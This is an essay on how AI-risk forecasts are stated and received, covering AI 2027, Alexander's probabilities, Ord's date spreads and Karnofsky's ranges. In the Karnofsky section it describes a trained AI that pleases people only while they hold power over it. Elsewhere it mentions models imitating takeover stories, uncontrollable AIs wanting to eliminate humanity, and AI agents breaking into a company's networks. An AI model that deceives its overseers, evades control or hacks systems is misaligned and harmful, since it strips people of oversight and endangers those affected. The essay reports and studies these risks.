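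*AI 2027* says in its introduction that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its writers hope to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future. In a footnote that a reader quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they acknowledge that some people make predictions in the hope of fulfilling them, but add, "We emphatically are not doing this". They also offered prizes for rival scenarios.

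By Huang's account, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the team didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to influence events that much. He planned to publish recommendations later, because people would understand them better once they had seen where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a public debate to lobbying a few powerful people. Huang found this reasonable but thought he probably underrated his influence and could have waited until the recommendations were ready. The scenario's large readership supports her point about his influence. The project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 appeared about fifteen months after the scenario.

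A prophecy can fulfil itself whatever the intentions behind it, so the footnote answers only part of Huang's criticism. But she also says the story is too much like science fiction to convince ordinary readers, and a forecast nobody believes can't change much. Her two complaints are consistent only if the scenario persuades the people who could speed up AI and nobody else. She does suggest that its natural audience is people in technology who are open to the idea but not yet convinced. Relatedly, one critic argues that most of the scenario's shakier assumptions would be worth at least $100 billion to OpenAI if they were true, so they would also make a good pitch to investors.

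In Jasmine Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Sun asked Kokotajlo about another way for the prophecy to come true. A language model trained on many stories about AI taking over might learn to behave like the AI in the stories. Kokotajlo said that a company whose AI would take over for that reason had built it badly. If you found raccoons living in the machinery of a moon rocket, he said, you should take them out, but you still shouldn't get on the rocket. This is a good argument for blaming the company, but it doesn't show that such stories are harmless, and he agreed that the company should remove *AI 2027* from the training data.

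Kokotajlo also told Sun that working on a scenario can uncover ways to change the future. The team played war games while writing, and in one of them the players asked a superhuman AI to invent a reliable lie detector, an idea none of the team had thought of before the game. America and China could then question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, so each could trust a treaty it would otherwise have refused. The device also helped cause a coup and a countercoup. Huang would have liked to give readers some of that experience by letting them change a decision in the story and see what followed.

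### Did anyone act on a forecast?

Forecasts influence other forecasters. Shah adopted the graph from Cotra's draft with a few modifications, which gave him a median of about 2055. He said he rarely found a model convincing enough to do that. Kokotajlo wrote under the same post that all discussion of AI timelines should begin with Cotra's framework, although he expected AI sooner than she did.

Anthropic has used a forecast to try to influence policy. In March 2025, as Redwood Research notes, the company told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. The date was part of its recommendations for the government's AI plan, so Anthropic evidently thought officials might act on it. To show that they did, someone would have to find a decision they would have made differently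 without the date.

Politicians have paid attention to *AI 2027* too, but that doesn't show that it changed a law or a budget. Even if it changed an official's mind, it might not have made a catastrophe less likely. In the story, China's intelligence agencies plan to steal the leading American company's AI, and the race between the two countries helps cause the bad ending. An official who read it might want a treaty with China, or might want to make sure that America wins.

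## What lies between a bare figure and silence?

An official who knows only that a forecaster expects AGI in 2027, or gives extinction a 10% chance, has to guess what else the forecaster believes. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the engineer Jake Gold complains that people give such figures too much credit, and that most who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic assume it is an expert estimate. Gold wants technologists to stop giving these figures. They could instead add the missing information, as several forecasters and institutions have tried to do.

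### Alexander's list

In June 2026 Scott Alexander published *My AI Opinions*, a long list of probabilities, most with reasons on both sides. He said he had recently had "a minor spat over someone misinterpreting my AI beliefs" and wanted one place to send people who asked.

Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause in AI research. He argues mainly that AI already seems clever enough in some ways, and that the length of tasks it can finish is growing fast enough to reach human level near the early end of his range.

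AGI could come sooner if AI speeds up AI research, though he thinks nobody knows how large that effect will be. It could come later if AI can't learn properly on the job, or if a shortage of computing power around 2028 slows progress more than he expects. He gives a 25% probability to dates after 2045, partly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly because some people he respects think AGI could be that far away.

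Readers can tell from these reasons which news ought to change his mind. If AI does most of the work in a leading laboratory and progress doesn't speed up, his case for an early date becomes weaker, though he doesn't say how much he would change his forecast.

The table shows how much of his view a shorter format would omit. The last row uses 2031, the year in what he calls his modal scenario.

| Format | His forecast in that format | What a reader couldn't tell |
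|---|---|---|
| Single date | "AGI by 2034" | That he gives it a 25% chance by 2027 |
| Minimum probability | "At least a 25% chance by 2027" | Whether he means 25% or 90% |
| Range of dates | "Between 2027 and 2045" | That half his probability lies outside the range |
| Word with a fixed meaning | "AGI by 2045 is likely", where "likely" means at least 66% | Whether he means 66% or 99% |
| Story | "AGI arrives in 2031" | How probable he thinks the story is |

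A story can still provoke a better argument than a set of percentages. Alexander said he wanted *AI 2027* to be concrete enough for readers to say "no, that's totally wrong" and write their own. Lunt did so in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Lunt thought the scenario was badly wrong and looked forward to gloating at Christmas 2027, but realised that this wouldn't count without a published prediction.

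Alexander also separates the arrival of AGI from its effect on jobs. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing at least half of all knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance that this will happen within ten. One reader overlooked this and challenged him to bet that employment in these jobs would be collapsing by the end of 2027. Others pointed out that he had never predicted that. If the two probabilities are independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by such a rapid takeover of jobs is

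0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%.

His overall probability that AI will do half of these jobs by 2030 should be a little higher, since AGI could also arrive in 2028 and spread within two years. If he had published only a date for AGI, the reader's mistake would have been hard to correct.

His p(doom) is harder to pin down. In *My AI Opinions* he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humanity could no longer stop will want to eliminate it. If they don't, he sees a further 30% chance that something else permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as an AI loyal to an abhorrent regime or a war on the way to superintelligence. Together these come to

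0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%.

Alexander's probability is about 20% if only AI wiping people out counts, and about 44% if every permanent catastrophe does. He calls the 20% figure his p(doom).

Alexander slightly adjusts even the 20% for his audience. He thinks his real figure is a few points above 20% if nobody pauses AI, and a few points below once he allows for a possible pause. He rounds both to 20% because people "get mad if you offer excessively specific probabilities like 18%". He also admits he may be too attached to a number that "doesn't sound too high or too low".

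Alexander is equally open that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project for his dates. Within the project, he prefers Eli Lifland's later dates to Daniel Kokotajlo's, for three reasons: he agrees with Lifland more often in conversation, he can't entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument about computing power, and he cites "cowardly Outside View reasons", meaning he doesn't want to stray too far from other people's opinions. Anyone averaging forecasts should therefore not treat his forecast and Lifland's as independent. Unlike Hinton, he gives no separate estimate based on his own reasoning alone.

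### A spread of dates instead of a year

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that everyone should spread their forecast over many years, and that a single year is a poor summary of it. His own median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years after his forecast. By transformative AI he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

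Ord argues that no one should be confident in a narrow range, because too many intelligent, well-informed people disagree. A forecaster who is sure about the next five years has to assume that nearly all her peers are wrong, even though they presumably judge better than she does about half the time.

Ord also points out that forecasters known for early dates give wide ranges. When he wrote his essay in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top human experts was 2028 and his median was 2030, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks most people would hear "four years" as "between three and five", and he jokes that they treat a named year as the time when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

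Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

The spread helped Ord decide whether to write another book. He had thought AI was too close for that, because a book would take about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. So the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, and a project that was clearly his best option before probably still is.

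One reader agreed with Ord but asked how to tell his friends, most of whom would need "an hour and a large napkin" to understand a distribution. People had found his attempt, "between 2030 and 2040", uselessly vague. Ord said he didn't yet know the best way, but suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI transforming the world before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That is easier to follow, but "can't rule out" could mean 2% or 40%. Another reader proposed giving the dates by which the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, similar to how American universities report the test scores of admitted students. Alexander used this format. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse over 90% of people even more.

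Another objection was that nobody could tell when Ord's milestone had been reached, because people might argue for years over whether AI *could* take over the world. Ord replied that he had no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. A forecast for AI replacing 99% of remote jobs is easier to check, but the date may depend on the last few jobs that people keep for legal or personal reasons. Those jobs hardly matter to someone asking how long there is to make AI safe.

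If everybody widens their forecasts in response to disagreement, it also becomes harder to learn who reasoned better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and another gives it 10%. If both move to 30%, their forecasts will be equally accurate whatever happens. One of Ord's readers tries to avoid this by publishing probabilities close to what he would believe if he deferred to no one. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five.

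### Karnofsky's 10 to 90%

A range of dates can be scored over many forecasts, because events should fall inside a good forecaster's 80% ranges about eight times out of ten. By contrast, Holden Karnofsky's range of 10 to 90% for an AI takeover, if transformative AI comes very soon, is a range of *probabilities*, so it is consistent with either outcome.

Karnofsky explained his uncertainty in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. Companies train AI by rewarding answers that people like, and he said nobody knows what such a system will do in situations unlike its training. It might stay helpful, or it might have learned to please people only while they hold power over it. He compared the problem to King Lear, who gave his kingdom to the two daughters who flattered him and discovered their real feelings only afterwards. Karnofsky thought the default course could "totally go fine" or "totally go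 disastrously", and was surprised by how few people believed both were possible.

His range still has practical consequences. In the earlier example, a safety measure that halves the chance of a disaster costing 100 units is worth 50*p* units, where *p* is the probability of disaster. Anyone who accepts 10 to 90% should pay up to 5 units for the measure and refuse to pay more than 45. But the range doesn't settle whether to pay a price in between, and many real arguments about AI policy are over such prices.

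He committed himself to even less in 2016, when he gave transformative AI a chance of "at least 10%" within twenty years. A critic complained that he had stated only a minimum, and worried that people in effective altruism tended to understate such probabilities in public. A minimum is easier to defend because it rules out only lower probabilities, but readers are likely to remember the number and forget "at least". Hubinger's "over 10%" is also a minimum, so someone who privately believed 60% could have written it.

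By July 2025 Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic, was willing to give a single figure. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, he put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if people stay reckless. If things not going well means the disaster in the example, the measure is worth up to 25 units. His new figure is in the middle of his old range, so he may not have changed his mind.

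Yann LeCun offers a comparison instead of a number. According to Axios, he says any guess at p(doom) is a wild one, but that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This leaves both probabilities open, so a reader who thinks nuclear war has a 30% chance this century could still conclude that AI deserves a great deal of worry.

### Words with official meanings

Some writers describe the odds entirely in words. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction from AI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that they would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Alexander's forecast leaves a 25% chance that AGI, even by his less demanding definition, will come after 2045. Readers can't tell how far they disagree with him, because one person might be moderately surprised by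 an event they had given a 25% chance, while another would keep that phrase for a 5% chance.

Bensinger and colleagues are much clearer about the condition on their warning. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. Someone who thinks the methods will improve in time can accept this warning and still be hopeful.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, assigns probability ranges to the words it uses for likelihood. "Very likely" means 90 to 100%, "likely" 66 to 100%, "about as likely as not" 33 to 66%, "unlikely" 0 to 33%, and "very unlikely" 0 to 10%. The panel also uses a separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, to tell readers how good the evidence is. AI-risk forecasters could usefully copy the confidence scale. The likelihood scale would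 suit them less well, because "unlikely" covers both a 12% and a 30% chance of extinction.

In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether people understand the climate panel's words as it intends. They showed sentences from its reports to people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, and asked what probability the authors had in mind. People's answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". They did better when the sentence included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

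If AI forecasters adopted the scale without printing the numbers, a writer who called a 5% risk of extinction "very unlikely" might therefore alarm readers more than she meant to. The worry with Kent's chart was the opposite, that "almost certainly not" would reassure them too much. Writing "very unlikely (about 5%)" would address both problems.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs on behalf of a group of governments, mostly describes what experts disagree about. According to the January 2025 edition, some experts think it implausible that people will lose control of AI, some think it likely, and others think it modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. According to the 2026 edition, progress up to 2030 could plausibly be slower, steady or much faster. This is a fair account of a divided field, and a minister can learn from it which outcomes to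 prepare for, but not how to divide a budget between them.

### Asking a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts who answer many dated questions, with rules for deciding the outcomes. Readers of its results can easily mistake the spread of the group's answers for one person's uncertainty. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania quotes quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from the 2024 survey of AI researchers. Unlike Alexander's three dates, these figures describe differences between researchers, each of whom might have been sure of their own answer.

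Some important questions, such as how fast AI will progress in general, have no obvious rule for deciding the answer. For this one, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would eventually say that each best matched reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves about half for moderate.

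The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, and readers objected that the figure meant something else. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but the first gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning a majority. A member of the panel admitted misunderstanding the question too, and the institute promised to correct its wording.

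The experts' written reasons help explain their numbers. One chose the moderate scenario because he expected that by 2030 AI would be doing software tasks that take people weeks or months. Another thought the same scenario "completely achievable even today". They must have understood the scenario differently, and nobody could have learned that from their percentages.

A well-chosen condition can also show where two people disagree. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gives a 77% chance of catastrophe by 2070, compared with 5% from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith asked what Soares would say if AGI arrived only after 2070, and Soares replied that the odds would be much better. So at least part of his pessimism comes from how little time he thinks people have.

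### One warning, rewritten

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he warned that AIs "will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything", as Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* reports. He didn't say when "soon" ends or what counts as "anything". Here is what a forecaster could write instead, with invented probabilities that Coxon might not accept:

> There is a 40% chance that an AI will pass the following test by 31 December 2028, if no law or agreement stops companies from training more capable AI before then. A government institute chooses ten large companies that have volunteered and have passed a professional security inspection within the past year. The AI has one week and no human help, and passes if it takes control of the main networks of at least nine. If nobody runs the test, the forecast is void. The main reason to expect a pass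 is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The main reason to doubt it is that companies can use the same AI to find and repair their weaknesses first. In six months, this estimate will probably be between 25% and 60%.

The range in the last sentence is more useful than Karnofsky's because readers can check it. If nothing surprising happens in the next six months and the forecaster then says 85%, she was wrong about how firm her estimate was. The condition protects her if governments stop AI development, but it also gives her an excuse if they only slow it down, so she should define what counts as stopping. The void rule is the greatest weakness, because the forecast is worthless unless somebody pays for the test.

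It also takes two paragraphs to replace one clause, and it covers only hacking. Coxon's real fear was that AI would kill everyone. To address that, the forecaster would also need to estimate the chance of extinction once an AI can pass the test, and she would have to defend that estimate by argument alone.
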